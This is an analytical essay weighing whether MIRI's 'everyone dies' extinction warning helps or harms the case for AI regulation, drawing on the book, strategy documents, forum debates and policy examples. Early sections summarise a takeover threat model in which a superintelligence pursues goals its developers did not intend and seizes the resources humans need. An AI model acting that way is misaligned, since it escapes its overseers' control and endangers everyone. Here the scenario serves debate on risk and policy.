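# Does Saying "Everyone Dies" Help or Harm the Case for AI Regulation?

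## The message, the people who use it and what would count as help or harm

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build systems that can do any mental work a person can do, and then systems that surpass people. Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have warned publicly that such a system could wipe out humanity, and many of them want governments to regulate AI for that reason.

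People who warn that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how to say it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, tells the public that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. This is an unhedged extinction message, meaning that it has no probability or qualifier attached. Most others who raise the subject give a hedged warning, saying that extinction or catastrophe might happen or putting a probability on it. Many of them are moderates, people and groups who want binding AI rules such as licensing, audits or reporting duties but do not ask for a worldwide stop. Some moderates think that MIRI's bluntness discredits everyone on their side and lets opponents dismiss the cause as "doomerism", from "doomer", a mostly hostile label for people who warn of AI extinction.

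### The claim and its condition

The best-known unhedged version of the message is the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their central claim is narrower than the title. They write that everyone on Earth will die if any company or country builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly the present understanding of AI. They deny that this is hyperbole. They also write that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", since the machine does not exist and governments can prevent it from being built.

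MIRI's online essay *The Problem* gives the fullest short account of the reasoning. It argues that AI will not stall at the human level, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire and adding computing power is easier than growing a bigger brain. On this account, a system able to carry out long, difficult projects will behave as though it has goals and will work around obstacles, much as a chess program works around its opponent's moves. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals. They train a network until it behaves well, but its goals may be only a rough stand-in for the ones they intended, just as natural selection favoured good nutrition and left humans with a sweet tooth. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take what humans need to live, without any malice towards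 them. Engineers would get one attempt, because tests on a system too weak to seize power are a poor guide to the behaviour of one that could.

The conclusion needs all five steps. A reader who gives each step a 90 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, gets about 59 per cent for the conclusion. So people who accept most of the argument can still give a hedged warning. MIRI's researchers would be unlikely to accept either the 90 per cent figure or the assumption of independence.

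MIRI does use numbers in some settings. In *The Problem*, its research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. In interviews, Soares has been less absolute than his book's title. In the Brazilian magazine Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* ("If I am right, there will be no survivors", 2026), he asked people to read the title as they would a warning that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. He allowed that a tree might catch the bus on the way down, but said sensible people stop the bus before they argue about the odds. He also noted that the title begins with "if". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, when the host asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares began his answer with the condition about modern methods.

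According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 per cent and does not think it inevitable. That estimate can be consistent with "everyone dies", though it may look like a retreat, because the phrase describes what happens if superintelligence is built. For example, someone who sees a 60 per cent chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 95 per cent chance that it kills everyone if so, would put the overall chance at 57 per cent (0.60 × 0.95). Few listeners who know only the title will make this calculation, and how they understand the title matters more for politics than whether the two claims are consistent.

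### Why MIRI turned to the public

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. He decided that this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed".

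MIRI explained what had changed in a strategy update at the start of 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them think that less work remained before someone could build a dangerous system. Outsiders were also more willing to listen than they had assumed. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay for TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's leaders concluded that alignment research would probably not succeed in time and that governments might act after all, so they put policy and communication ahead of research. They still considered the policy effort very unlikely to save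 humanity, but thought every alternative even less likely to.

One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage over other groups, and that regulators, government science advisers and decision makers in the laboratories needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, under the heading "Shut it Down", MIRI says its objective is to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, argued that lawmakers who do not grasp the danger will negotiate any bill down until it is useless. MIRI also makes a smaller request, that governments and laboratories build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later if they decide to.

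MIRI mainly addresses policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach the advisers they consult, especially those with a background in national security, and the general public, whose demands elected officials try to meet. It wants to keep arguing with deeply technical people because they can hold it to a high standard. It does not expect to win over most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and does not think it needs to.

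Several people had advised the communications manager to be "more diplomatic" and to stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without others dismissing them as unthinkable. She refused, on the grounds that other groups already do this, that audiences notice manipulation and that softer speech will not produce measures this large. Soares gives a related defence of candour in Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*|

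, a page of the book's online supplement. The strategy does count the cost: MIRI "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term".

This plan had proposed a short book for general readers, which came out in 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe it as an instant bestseller with admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Other groups have taken up the message. The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a video about the book's claim, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with a film meant for cinemas.

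MIRI wants governments to enforce an international halt to the development of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe applications. MIRI wants the halt to last only until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built it.

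### The one-sentence warning of 2023

The standard hedged warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

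The Center kept the statement short on purpose. It wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Because the statement included no probability, date or policy, people who agreed on little else could sign it, such as the chief executive of a company racing to build the technology and a man who wants that company stopped.

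### Severity, certainty and demand

People arguing over whether "everyone dies" is good politics often fail to separate three features of a message: how bad the predicted outcome is (severity), how sure the speaker sounds (certainty) and how drastic a policy the speaker asks for (demand). Each can change without the other two changing.

| Example sentence | Change from the top row |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence might kill everyone, so its developers should have to report their safety tests." | Starting point |
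| "Superintelligence might put millions out of work, so its developers should have to report their safety tests." | Lower severity |
| "Superintelligence will kill everyone, so its developers should have to report their safety tests." | Higher certainty |
| "Superintelligence might kill everyone, so governments should stop anyone from building it." | More drastic demand |

The sentence with higher certainty sounds odd, because a person sure of universal death would presumably want more than paperwork. Yet MIRI comes close to this position when it asks for an off-switch as an interim step. The sentence with the drastic demand sounds natural, and Soares's bus argument supports it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten can reasonably want a halt. MIRI's policy therefore does not depend on its certainty, and a critic could reject the unhedged message while supporting everything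 MIRI asks governments to do.

Many public figures hold positions in between. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build the technology as fast and as easily as they can (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). His number is not far from the one Soares gives for the next decade, although a takeover need not mean that everyone dies. The two differ more clearly in what they ask for. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, and has explained why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

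If voters react badly to the book's title, the cause could be the prospect of extinction, the certainty of "dies" or the worldwide ban they associate with it. An experiment that compares an extinction warning with a warning about lost jobs tests the effect of severity, but not whether "will" works better or worse than "might".

### Outcomes on which to judge a message

"Help" and "harm" are vague without a specific outcome that the message might increase or decrease. At least eight outcomes are relevant.

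- Belief in the risk: whether people think that AI could cause human extinction, and how likely they think it is.
- Salience: how high AI ranks among the problems people think matter. A voter can believe in the risk and still vote on the price of food.
- Support for rules: whether people favour licensing, audits, reporting duties and the like.
- Support for a halt: whether they favour an enforced international stop.
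- Mobilisation: whether concern turns into political action such as signing, writing, protesting or voting.
- The standing of moderates: whether officials and journalists still treat them as serious people.
- The views of researchers: whether specialists in machine learning take the risk more or less seriously, and whether they will say so in public.
- Laws passed: what legislatures enact.

Polls can measure belief quickly, but belief does not always lead to laws. Laws are the outcome the argument is ultimately about, and they have so many causes that it is hard to credit one to a slogan. Public support from politicians falls between the two. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports on a year of work in Canada for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Ishual briefed more than 135 lawmakers in person, and over 40 parliamentarians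 now publicly support the group's statement. That is firmer evidence than a poll because politicians put their names to it, but it can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of Ishual's persistence.

A message can do well on one outcome and badly on another. MIRI expects its strategy to increase public demand for regulation, but also to make little headway with most credentialed experts and lose it some invitations. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the film in MIRI's 2026 campaign stirs feeling about the loss of everything people love but never defines superintelligence or explains why it would cause that loss. If so, viewers might come away upset but no more convinced than before. This is one viewer's guess, and other readers of the post disagreed.

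The two camps would also judge the same event differently. Suppose a legislature, alarmed by talk of extinction, passes an audit law and then considers the matter closed. A moderate would say the alarm had helped. MIRI might call the law one of the "ineffective compromises" its strategy was written to avoid. The answer also depends on what the message is compared with. An unhedged message might do better than silence but worse than a hedged warning, so its defenders and critics could both cite the same data.

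Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether saying it works. Superintelligence built with present methods might kill everyone even if saying so flatly loses votes for every law that would help, and the claim might win those votes even if it is false. Evidence that the message persuades people is therefore not evidence that it is correct, and a convincing argument that Yudkowsky and Soares are right would not show that they chose their words well. MIRI's communications manager defended its tone partly by saying, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it," a defense that no poll could overturn.

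Whether a definite claim is true can affect whether making it helps or harms, because events can publicly contradict it. A commenter beneath MIRI's 2024 update worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress within a few years, even if the progress was not real, MIRI and its allies would lose so much credibility that they could not switch to another message. Another commenter accepted that risk, writing that people should trust MIRI's other opinions less if it turns out to be wrong about how hard alignment is.

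## Arguments that blunt warnings help

Defenders of blunt warnings argue that demanding a halt makes milder rules look reasonable, that it gives companies a reason to settle with moderates, that listeners take speakers more seriously when they do not sound embarrassed, and that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so. All but the last of these arguments depend on predictions about how other people will react.

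### Contrast and the Overton window

Officials rarely propose policies their colleagues would laugh at, and for most of them an international halt to AI development has been one. If credible people keep proposing a halt, listeners get used to the idea, and eventually a senator can raise it without embarrassment. Licensing also looks more like a compromise, because it is no longer the strictest proposal.

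This account combines familiarity and contrast. People become more open to a halt as the idea grows familiar, and licensing seems milder beside such an extreme demand. The contrast could help moderates even if nobody ever becomes more open to a halt.

The table illustrates this with invented ratings of how extreme one official finds each policy, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). In this example, she supports any policy she rates 5 or lower.

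| Policy | Nobody mentions a halt | Campaigners demand a halt: contrast wins | Campaigners demand a halt: association wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety tests | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Licensing | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Halt | not discussed | 9 | 9 |

Demands to halt AI development could make licensing look moderate by contrast, so that an official starts to support licensing although she still finds a halt absurd. She could instead judge everyone who worries about AI by the people demanding a halt, which would make licensing less likely. The idea of an Overton window does not predict which of these will happen.

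In *tlevin's shortform*, a 2024 post, tlevin says he thinks AI safety policy people have relied too much on the Overton window and too little on models in which radical proposals make the proposer's allies look unreasonable. He prefers a "ratchet", in which advocates win a small rule that is hard to reverse and brings the status quo closer to their ideal policy. On this view, licensing makes a halt more thinkable, rather than the other way round. He knew of little systematic evidence on either side and relied on his impression that the more effective people in Washington work this way.

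Joseph Overton developed the idea of the Overton window to help raise money for a libertarian think tank in Michigan. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* argues that the popular version, which people use to justify advancing bad ideas on purpose, is very different from his. This is a good objection to demanding a halt only to make licensing look mild, but it does not apply to MIRI, which wants a halt.

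Campaigners can point to some results. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, the group whose Canadian work Ishual described, reports that it ignored advice to speak of "downside risks" and concentrate on current issues. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported a campaign that names extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. So lawmakers can back such a campaign without ending their careers. But the count is ControlAI's own, the lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be sympathetic, and nobody briefed a similar group in softer language. ControlAI also calls extinction a risk, so its success is better evidence for naming extinction than for calling it certain.

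Events may have shifted the Overton window more than any campaigner did. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough, and that advocates should prepare for a sudden shift, most plausibly after an AI disaster. Researchers also cannot simply ask people what changed their minds, because people may forget what they used to think. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, the campaigner Holly Elmore describes people who remember being early supporters of gay rights but have forgotten how uneasy they once felt seeing two men hold hands. Similarly, someone who thought halting AI development was ridiculous in 2022 may sincerely report that she always thought it sensible.

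Even if contrast works as its defenders hope, it mainly supports making a drastic demand, which a campaigner can do without claiming certainty. It supports the unhedged extinction message only if it also works on beliefs, so that a scientist who puts the risk at 10 per cent may sound measured next to "everyone dies". That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and her estimate could equally remind listeners of the people who say 100 per cent.

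### The bargaining argument

Besides changing how a policy looks by contrast, the positive radical flank effect can work through bargaining, even if nobody changes their opinion of licensing. A company that dislikes licensing may accept it if the alternative is worse.

Suppose licensing would cost a company *c* and a halt would cost it *H*. Let *p* be the chance of a halt if the company blocks licensing, and *q* the chance if it accepts. The company does better to accept when

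*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

In an invented example, *c* is 5 and *H* is 100. If nobody campaigns for a halt, *p* and *q* might both be 1 per cent, which makes the right-hand side zero, so the company fights. If radicals raise *p* to 8 per cent while *q* stays at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 7, which is more than *c*, so the company should settle with the moderates even if none of its executives believes that AI is dangerous.

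The weak point is *q*, because the company gains from accepting licensing only if doing so makes a halt less likely. MIRI does not offer that trade. Even its interim request is for an off-switch, and an executive could reasonably see a licensing office as a step towards one. If accepting licensing leaves the chance of a halt at 6 per cent, the right-hand side falls to 2, and the company goes back to fighting licensing, perhaps harder than before.

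The bargain can still work without MIRI's agreement if legislators and voters calm down once licensing passes. In that case, *q* falls even if MIRI keeps campaigning as loudly as before. The radical flank therefore helps moderates most when the moderate law reduces political pressure, which is the outcome MIRI fears.

Researchers have measured radical flank effects in other movements, but the AI case is unusual in that the radicals also criticise the moderates in public. In a 2026 exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander accused MIRI and some allied campaigners of trying to sabotage every strategy except their own. Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, asked how criticism of an AI company interfered with anyone else's plans. He has a point about the companies' technical work. But a moderate lobbyist has a harder job when her own side publicly calls her proposals useless, though the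 quarrel might also persuade officials that she is no extremist.

The bargaining argument also assumes that someone is there to negotiate the deal. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke, who works on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says that most concrete progress on worst-case risks has come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and the export controls on advanced chips. He adds that many of these people had read warnings about AI risk years earlier. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is far from sufficient.

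### Confidence and embarrassment

Soares's main argument, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), is that people are very good at picking up social cues, so they are more likely to take the danger seriously when a speaker treats it as an obvious, serious threat than when he seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, which invites them to see the belief as shameful. He also thinks speakers can appeal to authority by asking dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and most cited researchers do not.

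Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years. The story suggests that the guests had misjudged their audience, but it does not show that a confident tone persuades people, since the official already believed what the guests were too timid to say.

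The better evidence is the praise that Soares and Yudkowsky collected for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. Soares describes how they gathered it:

- They sent cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied.
- Most people working in AI declined to comment. So did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private.
- They approached, as far as he recalls, seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
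- They also approached people through slight personal connections, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Almost all of these thought the issue important, and most gave a solid endorsement.

Five endorsements from seven requests is a high rate for a book with that title, and Soares is unusually open about the refusals. But the result is weak support for his conclusion that people are ready to hear about AI danger from someone who speaks bluntly. Seven people is a small group, and he and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask. The endorsers had a whole book of argument to consider, whereas most voters will see only the title. Above all, there was no comparison group of similar officials who received a book with a more hedged message, so the same people might have praised a hedged version just as warmly, or more so.

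The endorsements are also weaker than the book's title. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave a qualified one. On the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares and Yudkowsky quote him as sceptical that the current path leads to extinction, though he allows that this may be a failure of imagination and thinks their proposals deserve serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, calls the issue "incredibly serious". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, goes furthest, writing that the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. The quotations are good evidence that serious people will discuss extinction in public, but only weak evidence that they think it is certain.

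Bensinger argues that the book's title made its blurbs more striking. Praise from respected people for a book with a vague, inoffensive name would not have surprised anyone, he says, but the same praise for this one can startle readers. This seems right, but it also means that the title needed the blurbs, which MIRI can't attach to every advertisement and interview.

A commenter on Soares's post accepted his point about social cues but rejected the conclusion he seemed to draw from it. The commenter does not believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and argued that people could instead present it as obvious and sensible that the threat is real and society should do more about it. In the commenter's view, people should work out which position they hold with confidence and state it without shame. If so, moderates can use a confident tone too, and that tone is no reason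 to prefer the absolute claim.

Soares's own examples support the commenter. When asked to clarify, he listed statements he considered courageous, including that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and humanity should not be running it, and that AI is the listener's most likely cause of death. Neither statement means that everyone will certainly die. His examples of cowardice were statements that hide the speaker's main worry, such as talk of terrorists and bioweapons when the speaker mainly fears superintelligence. He also disapproved of asking people to care about a tiny chance of disaster when the speaker thinks the chance is large. Another commenter had warned that such appeals trigger a defence people have developed against conspiracy theories and get-rich-quick schemes.

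One critic in the same discussion pointed out that a speaker who treats a contentious claim as obvious leaves listeners wondering whether she thinks they are idiots, and makes it awkward for them to ask why she believes it. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners think. He used "courage" to mean stating the real worry plainly, which he thought a speaker could do while telling a senator that he need not agree. His advice is therefore more about what to say than how confident to sound, and much of the argument from social cues becomes an argument about honesty.

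### Saying what one believes

The honesty argument is that people who think superintelligence will kill everyone should not pretend to be worried about something else, both because pretending is wrong and because it does not work. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a secondary worry never quite makes sense when presented as the main one, so listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. They add that laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

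Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who helped draft it to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction and that the law needed teeth, but they did not follow the advice. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it.

One of the drafters took the bill's failure as proof that Soares had been wrong, arguing that the bill was slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz attacked AI regulation for putting America behind China, and that J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology firms. To Soares, such remarks showed that politicians thought they were dealing with an ordinary young industry and with companies trying to use regulation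 against their competitors. He thought their suspicion was understandable, because the bill's supporters were asking for annual reports, which seemed too mild a request from people who really believed that everyone was going to die.

That question has some force, but people often ask for less than they want because they think it is all they can get, and legislators know this well. A bill that mentioned extinction would also have been easy for opponents to attack. Soares concedes that his view and his friend's could each explain the veto, so it doesn't favor either. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of where the Overton window was, but was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been blunter. Blunt warnings that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

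Bensinger extends the complaint from one bill to the culture of Anthropic, the AI company, and of part of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. He describes a habit of "soft-pedaling" and trying to sound reassuringly mundane. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Bensinger objects that nobody outside the field knows what that means. He objects more strongly that Amodei told lawmakers long-term risks are abstract and distant, even though Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within years.

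Bensinger later apologised for first wording this in a way that made his criticism of effective altruists sound harsher than he intended. Scott Alexander replied that the reason people at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had not called the situation hopeless was that they "genuinely believe something different from you". Bensinger said he had never asked them to call it hopeless, but wanted their most visible statements to convey the alarm in their least visible ones.

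Alexander's point is nonetheless the main limit on the honesty argument. Honesty requires MIRI to say "everyone dies" only because MIRI believes it. Someone who puts the risk at one in four would be dishonest to say the same, and is not softening anything by saying "might". lukeprog says he differs from Yudkowsky mostly over how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood future technology, and that fear of what people will think has little to do with it. He still wants those who believe the stronger claim to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he considers the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action.

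Lukeprog's case also shows that a person can have more than one honest answer. Judging by his own reasoning alone, he thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to present conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. When he also considers comparable cases and the many people who disagree with him, he is more agnostic. It would be dishonest to hide both answers, but he could truthfully put either one in a headline.

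Listeners also find it hard to tell hedging from evasion. When the philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book, Bensinger thought he was broadly content with how AI development was going. A correspondent who knew MacAskill told Bensinger that, as he understood it, MacAskill found the situation scary and the companies reckless, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 5 per cent. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident but still found the review cagey, while the correspondent still found it clear. People with moderate views who want to be understood therefore have a reason to state their alarm as plainly as their doubts.

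### Why nobody can plan the window

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an April essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidmanheim (2026) criticizes the tactical reasoning on both sides. He accepts that people are penalized for voicing some opinions and that this changes over time, but he denies that anyone can predict how a particular statement will change it. A speaker would have to know which audiences matter, who will repeat the statement and in what form, what opponents will infer about the speaker's allies, and how everyone will respond to one another's reactions. Many of these people are also trying to manipulate the debate. He compares the problem to the stock market, where price movements are real but most people can't make money by trading on broad stories about the economy.

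He thinks people overrate their skill at this because they see only the successes. Once a majority supported gay marriage, it was easy to tell a story about how opinion had shifted, but nobody writes histories of clever slogans that had no effect.

This history weakens the case for softening warnings as a strategy. For years, he says, effective altruists who feared extinction talked about near-term harms and technical "alignment" to build credibility first. Then the technology made the public interested in AI almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without the preparation the movement had thought necessary. By then the movement's public statements were vaguer than its members' private beliefs. But he says that most of the credibility-building seems to have helped, and that effective altruists had never agreed about how large the danger was. He also warns that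 Bensinger's verdict on this history is the sort of tidy hindsight he distrusts.

The same reasoning counts against strategic exaggeration. A campaigner who privately puts the risk at 30 per cent, but says "everyone dies" to make licensing look moderate, is relying on a chain of reactions she can't foresee. Opponents may decide what her slogan means, as he thinks they did with "Defund the Police". Neither the contrast and bargaining arguments nor the fear of sounding alarmist can therefore justify misstating how large one believes the risk is.

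The honesty argument remains, because it does not depend on a forecast. Davidmanheim usually advises people to say what they think is true and not to say what they think is false. He adds that people who state their real views learn which objections recur and who actually agrees with them. But he grants that truthful speech has no special power to persuade, and that people have clearly stated plenty of true things and been ignored for decades. His advice gives MIRI a reason to say that everyone dies, and less certain people a reason to say that everyone might, but it gives neither a reason to expect that a law will follow.

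His scepticism can go too far. If nobody can forecast the effects of speech, nobody can be sure that plain speech does better than strategy, though he says it usually does. He also accepts that strategy can succeed where the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short and the speaker gets quick feedback, and he is unsure whether his rule covers legislative negotiation. The drafters of SB 1047 were in roughly that position, so his essay does not settle their disagreement with Soares. Soares's claim about social cues also involves a short chain of causes, from a speaker to the listener in front of her. Researchers could test it directly by giving similar listeners the same warning, some in a confident voice and others in an embarrassed one.

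## Arguments that blunt warnings harm

Many of the people who object to "everyone dies" want AI regulated too. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, calls them incrementalists and says they hope moderate speech will preserve good relations with universities, industry and government. They fear that the unhedged message makes officials distrust everyone who worries about AI and leaves listeners hopeless, and that it goes further than the case for regulation requires. Other critics think it serves as advertising for AI companies, or expect it to provoke opponents of regulation too early.

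### Association

An aide with ten minutes for AI can't check the arguments, so she looks for signs that a proposal is respectable. tlevin, whose 2024 post recommended a ratchet of small wins, thinks policymakers rely heavily on such signs, so he fears that radical proposals hurt moderates. He regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters", a charge dating from Yudkowsky's TIME article, as a clearly extreme idea. Sometimes it seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, and sometimes people cited it as a reason not to listen to the "doomers". Often they took it as a sign that the doomers were at least socially clumsy and did not understand politics.

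One person who replied to tlevin had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them about meetings. None of them complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that could not understand why something wasn't going to happen, for instance because a particular committee had to approve it. This person thinks that advocates alienate policymakers by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want, and that many officials are curious about the scenarios advocates are afraid to mention.

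This is some evidence against tlevin's claim, but these policymakers had presumably agreed to talk to an advocate, and few people tell a visitor that his ideas sound crazy. The question was also about visitors, whereas tlevin's claim is about what officials think of the visitors' allies. He answered that more radical proposals need better explanations and usually more complicated procedures. His example was a new agency to license training runs, which he said was outside Washington's Overton window at the time. Officials may therefore see someone who asks for licensing as radical, even if MIRI sees her as timid.

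The two also disagreed about small wins. tlevin pointed to the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave a government office legal authority and experienced staff that later rules could build on. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this win was easier to reverse than a ratchet requires. Another participant, with long experience in Washington, said that Congress now passes few bills and those tend to be big, which favours big requests. But some of those bills are collections of small proposals, so this does not clearly favour either strategy.

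William MacAskill, the philosopher whose review Bensinger had misread, gave a more concrete example in a comment on Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had tried to persuade a potential donor to start funding AI safety. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. MacAskill failed because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that impossible and was annoyed to hear such a "dumb idea". He guessed that the TIME article was largely to blame. If he was right, the article did a lot of harm, but this is a guess about one conversation, and he describes himself as "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares do good overall.

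In both cases, a drastic policy put people off. Neither tlevin's contacts nor MacAskill's donor objected that Yudkowsky was too sure of himself. A campaigner who said everyone "might" die instead of "will" die, but still demanded a halt, would probably have got the same reaction.

Leicht makes a broader version of the argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before MIRI's book came out. Only a small expert audience knows the case for AI safety in any detail, so he expects most people to form their view of it from protests and slogans. Opponents can then point to shared funders to link careful policy groups to the protesters, and he writes that senior officials already watch where the money comes from. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the moderates as clearly distinct, which he thinks is very unlikely here. MIRI's public attacks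 on moderates may make the moderates look more distinct, but opponents could still point to a shared donor.

### How likely does disaster have to be?

Governments regulate many things that will probably never go wrong. If *p* is the probability of disaster and *L* is the loss it would cause, the expected loss without a rule is *p* × *L*. A rule that removes a share *r* of the risk cuts the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost *C* if

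*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The table applies this to two invented cases. In both, the loss is $3,000 trillion, or $10 million for each of 300 million people. This counts only one large country's population and ignores future generations.

| | Licensing | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*C*) | $30 billion | $300 trillion, roughly ten years of American output |
| Share of risk removed (*r*) | 1% | 50% |
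| Loss prevented if disaster were certain (*r* × *L*) | $30 trillion | $1,500 trillion |
| Probability of disaster needed (*p*) | 0.1% | 20% |

To defeat the licensing rule on these numbers, an opponent would have to argue that the chance of disaster is below one in a thousand, but she only has to raise a reasonable doubt to defeat "everyone dies". Kraus (2025) attacks the book's thesis this way in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Unsettled questions about human extinction would normally be a good reason to regulate, but they count against someone who has said the answer is settled.

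Buck Shlegeris, the correspondent who corrected Bensinger about MacAskill's views, said that much weaker claims matter for decisions, and that the book emphasises a far stronger claim which, in his opinion, it fails to justify. Bensinger partly agreed. He said it mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI that people accept the case for a slowdown and for government involvement than whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 per cent or higher. That priority fits awkwardly with the book's title, which makes the stronger claim.

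Some readers accept the weaker claims while rejecting the strong one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who read a draft of the book, is much less confident of doom than its authors, but wrote on his blog that someone who agrees with only a quarter of it is likely to conclude that governments must be more cautious. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer finds that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states" but still thinks that nobody should be building superintelligence. The reviewer suggests that a presidential candidate should say that no company has the right to hand humanity's future to AIs, which is as blunt as MIRI's title but doesn't require estimating the probability of doom.

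MIRI's defenders can reply that someone who puts *p* above 90 per cent would mislead people by arguing as though it were 10 per cent. They can also point out that MIRI wants a halt, which needs a much higher probability than licensing does. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, says that when the stakes are astronomical, extraordinary precautions require only a non-negligible probability, not 0.99. But the halt in the table needs 20 per cent, which many worried people would consider too high.

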